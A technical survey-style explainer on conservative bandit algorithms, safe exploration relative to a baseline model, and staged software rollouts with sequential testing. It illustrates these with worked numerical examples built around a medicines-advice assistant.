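The algorithm uses the lowest plausible values on the left side of the inequality and the highest on the right. With a single landing page, the right side is calculated from the old page's average. When requests vary, the company never sees how the baseline would have performed on the requests sent to the new model, so it has to predict this with the linear model. CLUCB2 also requires a known positive minimum for the baseline's expected reward.

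CLUCB2's regret grows at the same rate as CLUCB's. The part due to caution is still constant, but it is proportional to 1/(αr)² instead of 1/(αr(αr + Δ)). In the example, these factors are 400 and 133, so this part roughly triples, without counting the larger constants in CLUCB2's bound.

The baseline's long record helps less than one might expect. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* notes that data from the baseline alone may determine the weights only in a limited subspace. The assistant's baseline has always used a detail level of 0.2, so its records, however many there are, fix θ₂ and the sum θ₁ + 0.2θ₃, but not θ₁ and θ₃ separately. For example, the weights (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) could be (0.875, −0.4, 0.125) or (1.0, −0.4, −0.5), since both sets fit the records perfectly. For interaction questions at a detail level of 0.6, however, the first set predicts 55% acceptable answers and the second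 30%.

### Gains on one group can pay for harm to another

Now suppose more detail helps with routine questions but hurts with interaction questions, where users misread long answers. At a detail level of 0.6, the rate rises from 90% to 95% for routine questions and falls from 50% to 40% for interaction questions.

| Per 1,000 requests | Baseline | Detail 0.6 | Lowest total allowed at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
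| 750 routine questions | 675 | 712.5 | no separate limit |
| 250 interaction questions | 125 | 100 | no separate limit |
| Total acceptable answers | 800 | 812.5 | 720 |

The total goes up, so the change satisfies the conservative constraint even with no allowed shortfall. With α = 0.1, the assistant could answer as few as 3% of the 250 interaction questions acceptably (7.5 answers) and still reach 720. An algorithm that learned the difference between the groups would go back to brief answers on interactions, because they earn more reward there. But the constraint doesn't require this, and it doesn't protect users who ask about interactions in the meantime.

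The per-round constraint rules this out because 0.40 is below the floor it sets for each interaction question, which is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Because the floor is relative to the baseline, it is lowest where the baseline is weakest. A baseline may also be safe overall but unsafe on one kind of request, and the per-round constraint then does little to reduce that danger.

### Exploring by small deviations

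Under a per-round constraint, the algorithm can't save up for a risky trial. Moradipari and colleagues instead learn from actions very close to the baseline's. Their algorithm, SCLTS, lists the actions whose lowest plausible reward is at least (1 − α)bₜ. It draws random weights from around its estimate and picks the listed action that would be best under them, a method called Thompson sampling. It uses that action only if past data cover every direction of the feature space well enough. Otherwise it plays

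(1 − w) × baseline action + w × random vector of length 1, with w = αr/(B + r′)

where r′ is the baseline's highest expected reward on any request. The deviation can lower the reward by at most w(bₜ + B), which is never more than αbₜ, so it is safe before the algorithm has learned anything. With α = 0.1 and the numbers above, w is about 0.024.

Only the assistant's level of detail can change. If θ₃ is between −1.2 and 1.2, levels from 0.16 to 0.24 change the reward by less than 0.05 and keep interaction questions above their floor. These small changes make it possible to estimate θ₃, which was impossible from the baseline's records alone, but the estimate improves slowly. A shift of 0.04 is a tenth of the jump from 0.2 to 0.6, and each answer provides about a hundredth as much information about the effect of detail.

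The number of these cautious rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, while the bound for the algorithm in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* is of order √T over T rounds. The logarithmic bound also scales with 1/α⁴, so halving the allowed shortfall α can multiply the number of cautious rounds by sixteen. In a simulation with two features, the baseline earned 0.5 and the floor was 0.4. The early deviations earned about 0.475, and the algorithm stayed above the floor for all 3,000 rounds shown.

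If the baseline's reward is unknown, an action's lowest plausible reward must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's highest plausible reward. The uncertainty then counts once for the action and 1 − α times for the baseline, for a total of 2 − α. Since the amount of data needed grows with the square of the precision, the bound rises by a factor of (2 − α)², which is 3.61 for α = 0.1 and always less than 4.

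Moradipari and colleagues also let the constraint apply to a quantity other than the reward, provided the algorithm gets feedback on both. The assistant could then maximise acceptable answers while keeping a separately measured safety score near the baseline's.

The method needs a continuous range of actions. The company can choose a detail level of 0.21 or a slightly different dose, but it cannot choose a reply halfway between those of two language models. Choosing between the models at random would again protect only the average.

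### Checking later, and counting what actually came in

In some later papers, the operator checks the constraint less often. If the operator checks only once every 1,000 requests, Garcelon and colleagues let the algorithm count in advance the reward it could still collect by playing the baseline until the next check. With only interaction questions and α = 0.1, the algorithm could give 100 useless answers in a row and then use the baseline for the other 900 requests, for a total reward of 450, exactly the minimum. If the operator checked after every request, the algorithm could give only about one useless answer in ten. Checking less often speeds up learning by concentrating the harm on whoever asks first. It also requires a known minimum time between checks, because if a check could come at any time, the algorithm has to meet the constraint after every request.

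They tested their linear algorithm, which shares the name CLUCB2 with a different algorithm, on Jester, a collection of joke ratings. Each simulated new user had the tastes of a real user who had rated all 40 jokes in the test. The algorithm had to learn these tastes from scratch, and the baseline was the tenth-best joke. At α = 0.01 over 100,000 rounds, the algorithm's regret was less than half of CLUCB's, and checking less often brought its regret closer to that of unconstrained linear UCB. Part of the improvement comes from using a single margin for chance, which grows with √m, while CLUCB's margin grows with √(dm).

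Du and colleagues' safety test for received reward can go in front of any bandit algorithm, including a linear one. It suits varying requests less well, because it requires the baseline's reward to stay within a known range above zero. For operators who dislike fluctuations, another version applies the constraint to the average reward multiplied by a weight, minus the variance.

### Neural networks and shared models

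Real rewards are rarely linear in a handful of features. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, replace the linear model with a neural network that predicts the cost of each action. They draw no confidence set around it, which is hard to do for general functions. The action with the lowest predicted cost gets most of the probability, and each of the others gets

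1/(K + γ × (its predicted cost − the lowest predicted cost))

where K is the number of actions and γ rises as trials accumulate. With two actions, predicted costs of 0.2 and 0.3, and γ = 100, the worse-looking one has a probability of 1/12. The algorithm draws an action and then runs a safety check, which adds up the predicted costs of the trials, the known costs of the baseline rounds and a margin for prediction error.

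The constraint caps total cost at 1 + α times the baseline's, which changes the meaning of α. If a bad answer costs 1, the assistant's baseline costs 0.2 per request, and α = 0.1 allows 0.22, so at least 78% of answers must be acceptable. With the constraint on reward, the same α required only 72%. Offsetting one worthless trial now takes 39 baseline rounds instead of nine.

The guarantee assumes that the true cost function belongs to the class of functions the network is learning from. The performance lost to caution grows with the logarithm of the run's length, which is somewhat worse than in the linear case. The margin in the check is large. With δ = 0.05 it is at least 37 after a single trial, so the assistant would need more than 1,800 baseline answers before a second trial. Deb and colleagues considered using observed costs in the check, which would satisfy the constraint, but they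 could not then bound how often the algorithm falls back on the baseline. They allow an unbiased estimate of the baseline's cost in place of the exact value.

Deb and colleagues turned six public classification datasets into bandit problems, in which the algorithm picks a class and learns only whether it was right. Over 5,000 rounds and ten runs, two neural versions had consistently lower regret than a conservative linear algorithm, and the researchers report that both kept to the constraint. This is good evidence that the approach can work beyond linear rewards, but the baseline always picked the same class, which is much easier to match than a competent assistant. The researchers also omitted the random perturbations that the theorems require from the networks and tuned the exploration parameter by hand.

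More data for the model can also come from related services. Lin and Moothedath (2026) consider many tasks at once in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, such as 100 hospitals that each use the assistant differently. With 100 features, separate models have 10,000 weights in total. If the hospitals differ only in how they combine two underlying patterns, about 400 numbers are enough. The algorithm starts with small deviations from the baseline at every hospital, estimates the shared patterns, and then chooses the action that looks best. Over N rounds and T tasks, its regret is of order √(rNT), compared with dT√N for separate learning, where r is the number of patterns and d is the number of features.

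After the first phase, the algorithm no longer checks individual actions. The proof that it meets the per-round constraint instead requires enough data to make the estimation error small, and assumes that the features of the chosen actions are independent draws from a normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive once the algorithm picks actions by their estimated reward. The operator doesn't need to know the baseline's exact reward if they know a lower and an upper limit on it.

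### If the reward model is wrong

The confidence sets above are valid only if some set of weights produces the true rates. The three-feature model has a single weight for detail, so it cannot represent an assistant whose detailed answers help with routine questions and hurt with interaction questions. Suppose half the replies to each kind of question use a detail level of 0.6 and half use 0.2. Least squares averages the gain of 0.05 on routine questions and the loss of 0.10 on interaction questions across all requests, and estimates a gain of 0.0125 for every request. Its prediction for detailed answers to interaction questions settles at about 0.456, just above the floor of 0.45, but the true rate is 0.40. More data only narrows the interval around the wrong prediction, so the per-round check eventually approves these answers, which break the constraint each time.

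Adding a term for detail on interaction questions would fix this model, and a neural network might learn the pattern without one. But a model that allows the groups to differ can't rely as much on data from routine questions, so it needs more trials on interaction questions, where mistakes are worse.

A minimum on the total is easier to enforce than a minimum on each request. Du and colleagues' check uses no reward model, so model error can't make it fail. Garcelon and colleagues' check uses a reward model only to estimate the value of the next reply, so an error can push the total below the minimum by about one acceptable answer at most. Both checks would pass here, because the total is 812.5 against a baseline of 800. Enforcing a minimum on each request requires a reward model, because it depends on a prediction about that request, which the running total can't provide.

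The company can compare the model's predictions with the results and return to the baseline when they disagree. Suppose the model predicts, from trials on routine questions, that 55% of detailed answers on interactions will be acceptable, but the true rate is 40%. About 41 detailed answers are then enough for a 95% interval to exclude the prediction. By that point, users have received about four fewer acceptable answers than the baseline would have given them. Testing after every answer requires a wider interval to limit false alarms, so it takes longer to detect the error.

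The comparison also has to separate detailed answers to interaction questions from brief ones, or it will miss the disagreement. Leaving the penalty aside, least squares makes the errors cancel over all requests, and also over all interaction questions, because the model has a weight for them. Returning to the baseline once the disagreement is found restores the old service, in which half of the answers about interactions are still unacceptable.

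## Limiting the total loss to the baseline when conditions change

The methods so far assume that a model's success rate on a given kind of request stays the same, but in a live service it may change. If a regulator withdraws a medicine, a baseline that still recommends it immediately becomes worse, while a candidate trained on newer data might not. Bandit theory handles such changes by assuming nothing about where the rewards come from. Its guarantees must hold even if an opponent who knows how the algorithm works sets every option's reward in every round (adversarial rewards). The algorithm therefore chooses options at random, so that the opponent can't predict which one it will pick.

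Regret here means the loss relative to the best single option over the whole run, which is a weak standard when conditions change. Suppose the baseline gives acceptable answers 80% of the time, while a candidate does so 90% of the time for 50,000 requests and 60% of the time for the next 50,000. The best single option is the baseline, with 80,000 acceptable answers. A company that served the candidate for the first 50,000 requests and then switched to the baseline would get 85,000, but an algorithm that got only 80,000 would still have zero regret.

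### A fractional shortfall without fixed averages

Wu and colleagues adapted Conservative UCB to adversarial rewards. The baseline still earns a fixed, known μ₀, but the alternatives can earn anything between 0 and 1. Because an alternative has no true mean to estimate, confidence intervals don't help, so the safety test adds up the rewards received so far, as in Du and colleagues' later method. Whenever the test allows a trial, a standard adversarial bandit algorithm picks the option. The constraint then holds in every round, however the rewards are chosen.

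Keeping to the limit adds more regret here than with fixed averages. When averages are fixed, a poor page uses up a limited amount of the budget before UCB drops it. An opponent can make a poor page good later, so the algorithm has to keep checking, and its regret after t rounds is of order √(Kt). Each round of the baseline saves αμ₀, so the savings overtake √(Kt) only after about K/(αμ₀)² rounds. For Zonlex, with K = 4 and αμ₀ = 0.05, that is 1,600 rounds, compared with K/(αμ₀) = 80 for fixed averages, leaving out constants and logarithms. With the constants, the extra term in the bound is above 50 million for a run of 10,000 rounds at δ = 0.05, so only its order is informative. Wu and colleagues could not say whether the larger regret comes from their algorithm, their proof or the problem itself.

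### From a fraction to a fixed limit

A shortfall limit set as a fraction α allows a larger total loss the longer the system runs, unlike a fixed limit. The medicines assistant's fixed limit of 20 acceptable answers corresponds to an α of 0.00025 over 100,000 requests and 0.000025 over a million.

Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard" when α shrinks in this way, because the budget for exploration is then constant. If the total loss over n rounds is limited to a fixed amount C, αμ₀ equals C/n. The term K/(51.5 × αμ₀) in their lower bound on regret then becomes Kn/(51.5 × C), which grows in proportion to n.

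A fixed allowance for lost answers limits the number of trials the company can run. Suppose the candidate's true rate of acceptable answers is either 0.78 or 0.82, against 0.80 for the baseline. If it is 0.78, each trial loses 0.02 acceptable answers on average, so an allowance of 20 allows 1,000 trials. Estimating the rate to within 0.02 takes about 1,500. The company therefore has to stop before it knows whether the candidate is better or worse than the baseline. If the true rate is 0.82, staying with the baseline loses 0.02 acceptable answers per request, or 2,000 per 100,000 requests. Larger differences can be detected within the allowance. A candidate that is worse by 0.1 uses up the allowance after 200 trials, but about 60 are enough to detect the difference.

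In general, a total loss allowance of C permits C/Δ trials of an option that is worse than the baseline by Δ, while detecting a difference of Δ takes a number of trials proportional to 1/Δ². Differences below roughly 1/C therefore go undetected, and missing an improvement of that size means a loss of about n/C over n requests.

Lattimore proved that every algorithm faces this trade-off. If an algorithm's worst-case regret to one of K options over n requests is B, its worst-case regret to some other option is at least of order nK/B. The best achievable combinations form the Pareto regret frontier, on which lowering the regret to one option always raises the regret to another. With two options, the product of the two regrets must be at least about n. Over a million requests, an algorithm could have a regret of about 1,000 to each model, or 100 to the baseline and 10,000 to the candidate, or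 10 and 100,000. The theorem holds even when each option's average reward is fixed, so the trade-off can be no better when rewards are adversarial.

### Scoring both models on every request

Lattimore's theorem assumes that the company learns about the candidate only by using it (partial, or bandit, feedback). If the company instead learns every option's reward in every round (full feedback), keeping the loss to the baseline under a fixed limit adds very little regret to the candidate. Lattimore cites a 2005 result by Hutter and Poland, in which the operator gives each option a starting weight ρ. Over n requests, the regret to that option is then at most of order √(n × log(1/ρ)). For a million requests, a baseline weight of 1 − 1/n limits the regret to the baseline to about 1. The candidate starts with the remaining weight of one millionth, which limits the regret to it to about 3,700, compared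 with about 830 if both models start with equal weights.

For the medicines assistant, full feedback would mean that both models answer every request, the user sees one answer, and both answers are scored. This is possible when the score depends only on the reply, for example when a pharmacist reads both answers or when software tests check generated code. Hu and colleagues give other examples in their paper on COMPASS-Hedge. Market prices show what every portfolio would have earned, and a moderator's verdict on a post can be used to score all the automatic filters. They also include medicine dosing, where the patient takes one dose and a model estimates the response to the others, so the feedback is full only to the extent that those estimates are right.

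Full feedback is not available when the reward depends on what the user does next, which is also a limitation of simulated deployment. In a longer conversation, even the user's second message depends on the first reply. An agent that sends emails or edits files would need a second copy of its environment. Scoring can also be too expensive to do for every request. If a company's pharmacists can score only one request in 100, the company gets full feedback on that request and none on the other 99.

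### Phased aggression

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) builds on phased aggression, a method Even-Dar and colleagues proposed for full feedback in 2008. The system sends each request to an ordinary learning algorithm (the learner) with probability w and to the baseline otherwise. Let R be the most regret the learner can have over the whole run. With full feedback, two models and a million requests, R is roughly 1,000.

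1. The system starts with w = 1/R, so the learner handles one request in 1,000. At worst the learner ends up R behind the baseline, which puts the whole system w × R = 1 behind.
2. The system tracks how far the best option has pulled ahead of the baseline since the phase began. When the lead exceeds 2R, the phase ends. The learner is at most R behind the best option, so it must be at least R ahead of the baseline, and the system is at least 1 ahead.
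3. The system doubles w, resets the learner and starts the next phase. It continues in this way until w reaches 1.

The second phase can lose 2 acceptable answers, but the first has gained 1. The third can lose 4, but the first two have gained 1 and 2. Each phase can lose only one more acceptable answer than the earlier phases have gained, so the expected total never falls more than about 1 behind the baseline. The operator doesn't need to know the baseline's average reward, because the test only compares results observed as it runs.

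The drawback is that the system switches slowly. If the candidate beats the baseline by 0.1 on every request, each phase lasts 20,000 requests, and the learner takes over completely after ten phases, or 200,000 requests. By then the company has lost about 18,000 acceptable answers compared with switching at once. A larger gap shortens the phases but doesn't reduce this loss, because each phase ends only when the baseline has fallen 2,000 answers behind. The system therefore loses about 18,000 acceptable answers even if the withdrawn medicine cuts the baseline's rate to 40%. A limit on regret to the baseline doesn't cover this loss. An operator who noticed the problem would switch by hand much earlier.

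The limit also does not protect the users of any particular phase. In the tenth phase, w is 0.512, and if the candidate suddenly deteriorates, the system can give 512 fewer acceptable answers than the baseline would have. The total stays within the limit because the earlier phases gained 511, but those gains went to other users.

### COMPASS-Hedge

A worst-case R is much larger than necessary if conditions are stable. When the averages are fixed and the best of K options leads by Δ, the learner's regret is of order log K/Δ, or about 7 for two models and a gap of 0.1. A threshold of 14 would then be enough, instead of 2,000, but the company can't know beforehand whether conditions will be stable.

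COMPASS-Hedge, which Hu and colleagues published in March 2026, estimates R as it runs. Its learner is Hedge, a standard algorithm that shifts probability away from options as their losses accumulate. The system first assumes that R is 2 and runs phased aggression on that basis. When the learner's observed regret exceeds the assumed R, the system at least doubles R, returns w to about 1/R and starts again. Hu and colleagues prove three bounds, which hold for any baseline policy, including one that always uses the same model:

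- regret to the baseline, whatever the rewards: O(log² n)
- regret to the best option, adversarial rewards: O(√(n log K) × log² n)
- regret to the best option, fixed averages: O(log K × log² n/Δ)

The first bound grows slowly with n, on the order of log² n, because there can be about log n restarts, each with a shortfall of order log n. For a million requests, log² n is 191. The second expression is about 159,000 for two models, ignoring constant factors, which is more than the 100,000 lost by never using a candidate that is better by 0.1 per request. Hu and colleagues attribute the logarithms to not knowing in advance how large the learner's regret will be, and they leave open whether a different design could avoid them.

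The adversarial bound also requires a limit on how strongly the environment reacts to the system's past behaviour. The total effect of past events on expected rewards must stay below a constant times √m over any stretch of m requests. Ordinary users probably don't react more strongly than that. Attackers might if they find a prompt that defeats the candidate and share it with thousands of others, which would weaken the bound.

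Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm in a randomly generated game with 12 options, against an opponent who alternated between two strategies for 50,000 rounds. They varied the baseline from the best possible strategy to a uniformly random one. The algorithm's average regret fell towards zero in every case, while a bad baseline used alone kept losing at a constant rate. But in this test they ended a phase at a lead of 0.1R instead of 2R. The proof needs the higher threshold to show that each phase gains enough to cover the next phase's losses, so the experiment supports a riskier version of the algorithm than the one with the guarantee.

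Another experiment used daily S&P 500 data from 2015 to 2024, with each stock as an option. COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to an index fund throughout and had less regret relative to Nvidia, the best stock in hindsight, than two versions of plain Hedge. The result is encouraging, though it comes from a single market history.

### Learning from the chosen option only

With partial feedback, phased aggression has to estimate the losses it doesn't observe. Müller and colleagues do this with importance weighting. If the system picks an option with probability 0.1 and observes a loss of 1, it records a loss of 10 for that option, and it records 0 whenever it picks something else. These estimates are correct on average, but an option with a probability of one in 1,000 can produce a recorded loss of 1,000, which makes the phase test far too noisy.

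To prevent this, Müller and colleagues assume that the baseline uses every option with probability at least p. Under this assumption, no recorded loss can be much larger than 1/p while w is small. They prove that the regret to the baseline is at most 1 and the regret to the best option is of order √n/p, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that any algorithm with constant regret to such a baseline has worst-case regret to the best option at least of order √(n/p).

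This is consistent with Lattimore's theorem, which concerns regret to a single option. A baseline that mixes options already does some exploring, and that exploration adds no loss relative to the baseline. With p = 0.1, the baseline sends at least 10,000 of 100,000 requests to the candidate without using any of the allowance.

Whether a real incumbent meets the assumption depends on what counts as an option. If the options are the two models, an incumbent that answers every request doesn't meet it, because the candidate has a probability of zero. The company can declare a new baseline that uses the old model for 90% of requests and the candidate for 10%. But if the old model averages 0.8 and the candidate averages 0.5, the new baseline averages 0.77, which means 3,000 fewer acceptable answers over 100,000 requests than the old model would have given. This shortfall doesn't count as a loss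 under the guarantee, because losses are now measured against the new baseline.

If the options are individual replies, a language model that samples from its full distribution gives each one a positive probability. But a reply of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. With p this small, √(n/p) is less than n only after about 10³⁰ requests. Developers also often block unlikely tokens, which gives many replies a probability of exactly zero.

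A short list of reply types suits the theory better. The baseline that answers in detail with probability 0.4 and otherwise refers the user to a pharmacist has p = 0.4. The algorithm could learn to give detailed replies more or less often, but it would use the same mix for every request because these methods ignore the request's content. Müller and colleagues suggest leaving out options the baseline never uses, which preserves the guarantee relative to the baseline but limits the algorithm to combinations of what the baseline already does.

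They did this in experiments with Kuhn poker, a three-card game. The baseline was the minimax strategy, which doesn't lose on average to any opponent. Removing the actions it never uses left p = 1/3. In matches of 1,000 rounds, repeated five times, the algorithm lost no money to the minimax strategy or to a standard learner. Against two weak opponents, it first earned about as much as the baseline, then began winning at nearly the best possible rate. So the method can find improvements among the baseline's own actions, at least in a very small game.

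### Late feedback

Phased aggression raises w only after the system has moved ahead of the baseline. If reports arrive late, the system may be ahead only in the reports received so far, and the missing ones could cancel that lead. The system would then take a larger risk without the gains that are supposed to offset it.

Prudent-Banker, which Hu and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a margin to the threshold for the missing reports. The margin depends on the total delay D, the sum of the delays of all reports. Because D is unknown at the start, the algorithm uses an estimate. When the observed total exceeds the estimate, the algorithm sets a new estimate at twice that total and returns to a small w. Its learner is a version of online mirror descent, the family of algorithms that includes Hedge, adapted to delays. The regret to the best option is of order √(n/p) + √(D/p), ignoring logarithms,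 and the regret to the baseline is of order 1 + log D. Without delays, the regret to the baseline is constant and the regret to the best option matches Müller and colleagues' lower bound, which their own algorithm did not reach.

The margin is (√(8D + 1) − 1)/p, where D is the total delay. If m reports are missing, their delays add up to at least 1 + 2 + … + m, so at most (√(8D + 1) − 1)/2 reports can be missing, and the margin includes 2/p for each. When delays are steady, this margin is much larger than necessary. Suppose every report on the medicines assistant arrives 500 requests late and p is 0.1. At most 500 reports are missing at any time, so a margin of 10,000 would cover them. But after 100,000 requests, D is about 50 million and the formula gives a margin of about 200,000.

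If the candidate beats the old model by 0.1, it beats the 90/10 baseline by 0.09 per request, and its lead would take about 50 million requests to exceed the margin. Until then, the system does almost exactly what the baseline does. This keeps the regret to the baseline low, but the company learns almost nothing useful. Hu and colleagues prove that regret of order √(D/p) is unavoidable for some patterns of delay. Their proof uses blocks of requests whose reports all arrive after the block has ended. A company that knows its delays are short and steady may be able to achieve lower regret.

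Hu and colleagues tested Prudent-Banker on synthetic data with 100 options, 50,000 rounds and a best option that changed over time. They ran it without delays, with moderate random delays and with occasional very long ones. Its shortfall against the baseline stayed bounded in all three cases, and under delays it was repeatedly ahead of the baseline. It also had lower regret than a version of Wu and colleagues' adversarial method.

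The baseline in these tests used the option that was best in hindsight about 90% of the time and each of the other 99 options one time in 1,000. Hu and colleagues chose it to favour the competing methods, and Conservative UCB, which had the best option as its default, came slightly closer to matching that option than Prudent-Banker did. A company never has such a baseline, because it would have to know in advance which option will turn out best. The baseline left so little room for improvement that the tests are better evidence of whether Prudent-Banker avoids losses than of how quickly it would replace a mediocre baseline.

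## Staged release of new versions in live services

The algorithms above can switch models at every request, but online services usually change versions more gradually. They give a new version to a small share of users, compare its results with the current version's, and then raise the share or withdraw the new version. Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers spread an update over seven days, as Li, Mao and Bojinov note in *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023).

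The comparison is an A/B test, in which the service assigns users at random to the old version (the control group) or the new one (the treatment group). Any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must therefore come from the version. Engineers call the test a canary test when its purpose is to catch faults before a full release.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out that any fault still harms the users in the treatment group. The company therefore wants to stop as soon as the evidence is clear, which requires checking the results often. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way.

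### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

Suppose the medicines assistant sends equal numbers of requests to the baseline and the candidate, and the two are equally good. An ordinary test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the observed rates differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. If the company tests once, at a sample size it fixed beforehand, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If it tests five times at equal intervals and stops at the first alarm, the chance is about 14%, and with ten tests about 19%. If it keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) found that developers at Netflix repeated tests designed to be used once in this way because they wanted to catch faults early.

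A sequential test stays valid each time the company checks the results. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) use one in a system they developed at Uber, described in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*. The test computes a ratio that measures how much better the data fit a range of possible differences between the two versions than no difference at all. The ratio starts at 1. If the versions are equally good, its expected value after the next result always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. So if the company raises the alarm only when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often it checks.

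The same test gives a confidence interval for the true difference that holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

observed difference ± √( V(V + τ)/τ × [2 log(1/δ) + log((V + τ)/V)] )

Here V is the variance of the observed difference, and τ is the variance of the differences that the company considers plausible. With δ = 0.05, τ = 0.05² and 1,000 answers from each model, about 80% of them acceptable, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary test.

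The wider margin is worth having because the company can stop early when the candidate is very bad. If the candidate's true rate is 50% and the observed rates match the true ones, the test detects the problem after about 85 answers from each model, when users have lost about 26 acceptable answers. Detecting a drop to 75% takes about 1,280 answers from each. An ordinary test with an 80% chance of detecting that smaller drop needs about 1,090 from each. If the company waited for all of them, users would lose 327 acceptable answers with the 50% candidate.

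*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) combines sequential tests with regression adjustment, which removes predictable differences between devices from the comparison. In a canary test at a streaming service, this gave a result sooner.

The 5% guarantee limits how often the company withdraws a harmless candidate, but not how many users a harmful one reaches. A test may also raise no alarm simply because it has too little data. A company that wants to protect users can instead raise the candidate's share only when the interval rules out a drop of more than two points. If the models are equally good, this takes about 8,300 answers from each. Lindon and colleagues add a similar stopping rule, which ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. This also lets developers calculate the largest sample they could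 need.

### Uber's staged rollout

In Zhao and colleagues' example schedule, the new version goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. Until the last stage, a control group of equal size gets the old version, and the system leaves all other users out of the comparison.

The groups have to be the same size because conditions change between stages. Suppose both models answer 90% of Monday's questions acceptably and 70% of Tuesday's, which are harder. If the candidate gets 100 of 1,000 requests on Monday and 500 of 1,000 on Tuesday, and the baseline gets the rest, the candidate's overall rate is 73% and the baseline's is 83%. The candidate looks ten points worse only because a larger share of its questions were hard.

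Another problem is that ten sessions from one user contain less information than ten sessions from ten users, so a test that treats all sessions as independent raises too many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues divide the users into ten random groups, recompute the average with each group left out, and estimate the variance from how much the results differ. On a week of real data with hourly tests, this method kept false alarms below 5%, while the uncorrected sequential test exceeded that rate.

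The system also needs a rule for the size of the next stage. It can follow a fixed timetable, or it can aim for the sample needed to detect the smallest drop that matters to the developer (the power-based rule). The third rule limits the probability that total harm exceeds a tolerance C. With a probability limit of 5%, it requires

P(N × d ≤ −C, given the data) ≤ 0.05

where N is the number of users who will have had the new version by the end of the next stage, and d is its average effect per user, for example on orders. The system describes its knowledge of d by a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, which combines a prior guess with the results so far. The largest N that meets the condition is

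N = C/(1.645 × s − m)

If m = 0, s = 0.02 and the company tolerates a loss of 50 orders, N is 50/0.0329, or about 1,520 users. Halving s to 0.01 doubles N to about 3,040. If the results suggest that the new version loses one order per 100 users (m = −0.01) while s stays at 0.02, N falls to about 1,170.

A fixed tolerance can also stop a harmless release. Suppose 80% of users place an order and the two versions have done equally well with 800 users each. With little prior information, s is then 0.02, so the rule allows 720 more users, for a total of 1,520. Reducing s to 0.01 takes 3,200 users in each group, but the rule would then allow a total of only 3,040. If the results stay equal, the release stops growing at about 2,890 users, because the remaining uncertainty about d, multiplied by a larger number of users, would exceed the tolerance.

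Zhao and colleagues suggest setting C high enough for the sequential test to detect the smallest drop that matters. They apply the risk rule only up to 50% of users and use a power calculation for the step to 100%. (Their formula for the 50% cap swaps the minimum and maximum. As printed, it would send every new version to at least half of all users.) The step from 50% to 100% doubles the number of people exposed, with no limit on total harm. If the smallest drop that matters is 0.05, a drop of 0.01 can easily go undetected, which would mean 10,000 lost orders among a million users.

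Zhao and colleagues compared the rules on synthetic sessions with a 70% success rate, running each test 200 times. In the A/A tests, the two versions were identical, so any alarm was false. In the A/B tests, they added an artificial change of 5% on average and treated it as harm. The system tested for harm every hour and could move to the next stage once a day. The researchers set the risk rule's probability limit to 10%.

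| Synthetic data | Slow timetable | Fast timetable | Power-based | Risk-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/A: false alarms | 4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| A/A: hours to full release | 61 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| A/B: harm detected | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 98% |
| A/B: hours to detection | 63 | 55 | 57 | 52 |
| A/B: average total loss | 136 | 137 | 132 | 136 |
| A/B: runs over the tolerance | 5% | 9% | 7% | about 10% |

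The risk-based rule was the fastest in both kinds of test, but it didn't reduce the average loss, and the slow timetable exceeded the tolerance half as often as the rule did. The rule's advantage is that the company chooses the risk beforehand and gets roughly that risk. With real data from one release and the same artificial change, the risk-based rule exceeded the tolerance in 12% of runs and the fast timetable in 22%. All these tests used harms close to the size the system was set up to detect, so they provide little evidence about smaller ones.

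### One budget for the whole release

Zhao and colleagues apply their probability limit separately at each stage. With a limit of 5% and ten stages, the bound on the chance of exceeding the tolerance at some point rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Li and colleagues instead set one budget for the whole release and require that the total loss stay within it with probability at least 1 − δ. They give each stage t a failure probability qₜ, so that

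(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_T) ≥ 1 − δ

For ten equal stages and δ = 0.05, each q is about 0.5%.

Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget the earlier stages have used. This depends on how the treated users would have done with the old version, which nobody can observe, so the algorithm infers it from the control group. It then picks the largest treatment group, up to half of the users, for which the chance of exhausting the budget is at most qₜ. If even the smallest group is too risky, everybody gets the old version. Gains in one stage add to the budget for the next, but users on the old version add nothing, whereas baseline rounds in Conservative UCB do add to the budget.

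The company can also hold back part of the budget. In one simulated release, the new version started out worse than the old one and improved at each stage, as it might if developers were fixing faults between stages. Saving budget in the early stages made the whole release faster, because more was left once the new version was worth releasing to more users.

The proof assumes normally distributed results with stable averages, and its probability is an average over all the candidates possible under the prior, so a particular bad candidate may have a higher chance of exhausting the budget. Li and colleagues checked the limit with 5,000 simulated releases, each with ten stages of 500 users. At a tolerance of 5%, the releases exhausted the budget about 1.2% of the time, and the rate was similar for yes-or-no outcomes and for outcomes with many extreme values. The limit failed when the new version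 got worse at every stage, because the algorithm predicts the next stage's results from past ones.

The researchers also compared their method with a form of Thompson sampling from clinical trials, which sets the new version's share of users according to the probability that it is better. A parameter c controls how strongly the share responds to that probability. If the probability is 0.1, the usual formula gives the new version 25% of users with c = 0.5, 10% with c = 1 and about 1% with c = 2. In the simulations, a small c gave the new version too many users at the start, and a large c made the release too slow. Thompson sampling also overspent the budget, as expected, since its formula doesn't include one. The comparison supports adding a budget, but it is weak evidence of how the researchers' method compares with others that already have one.

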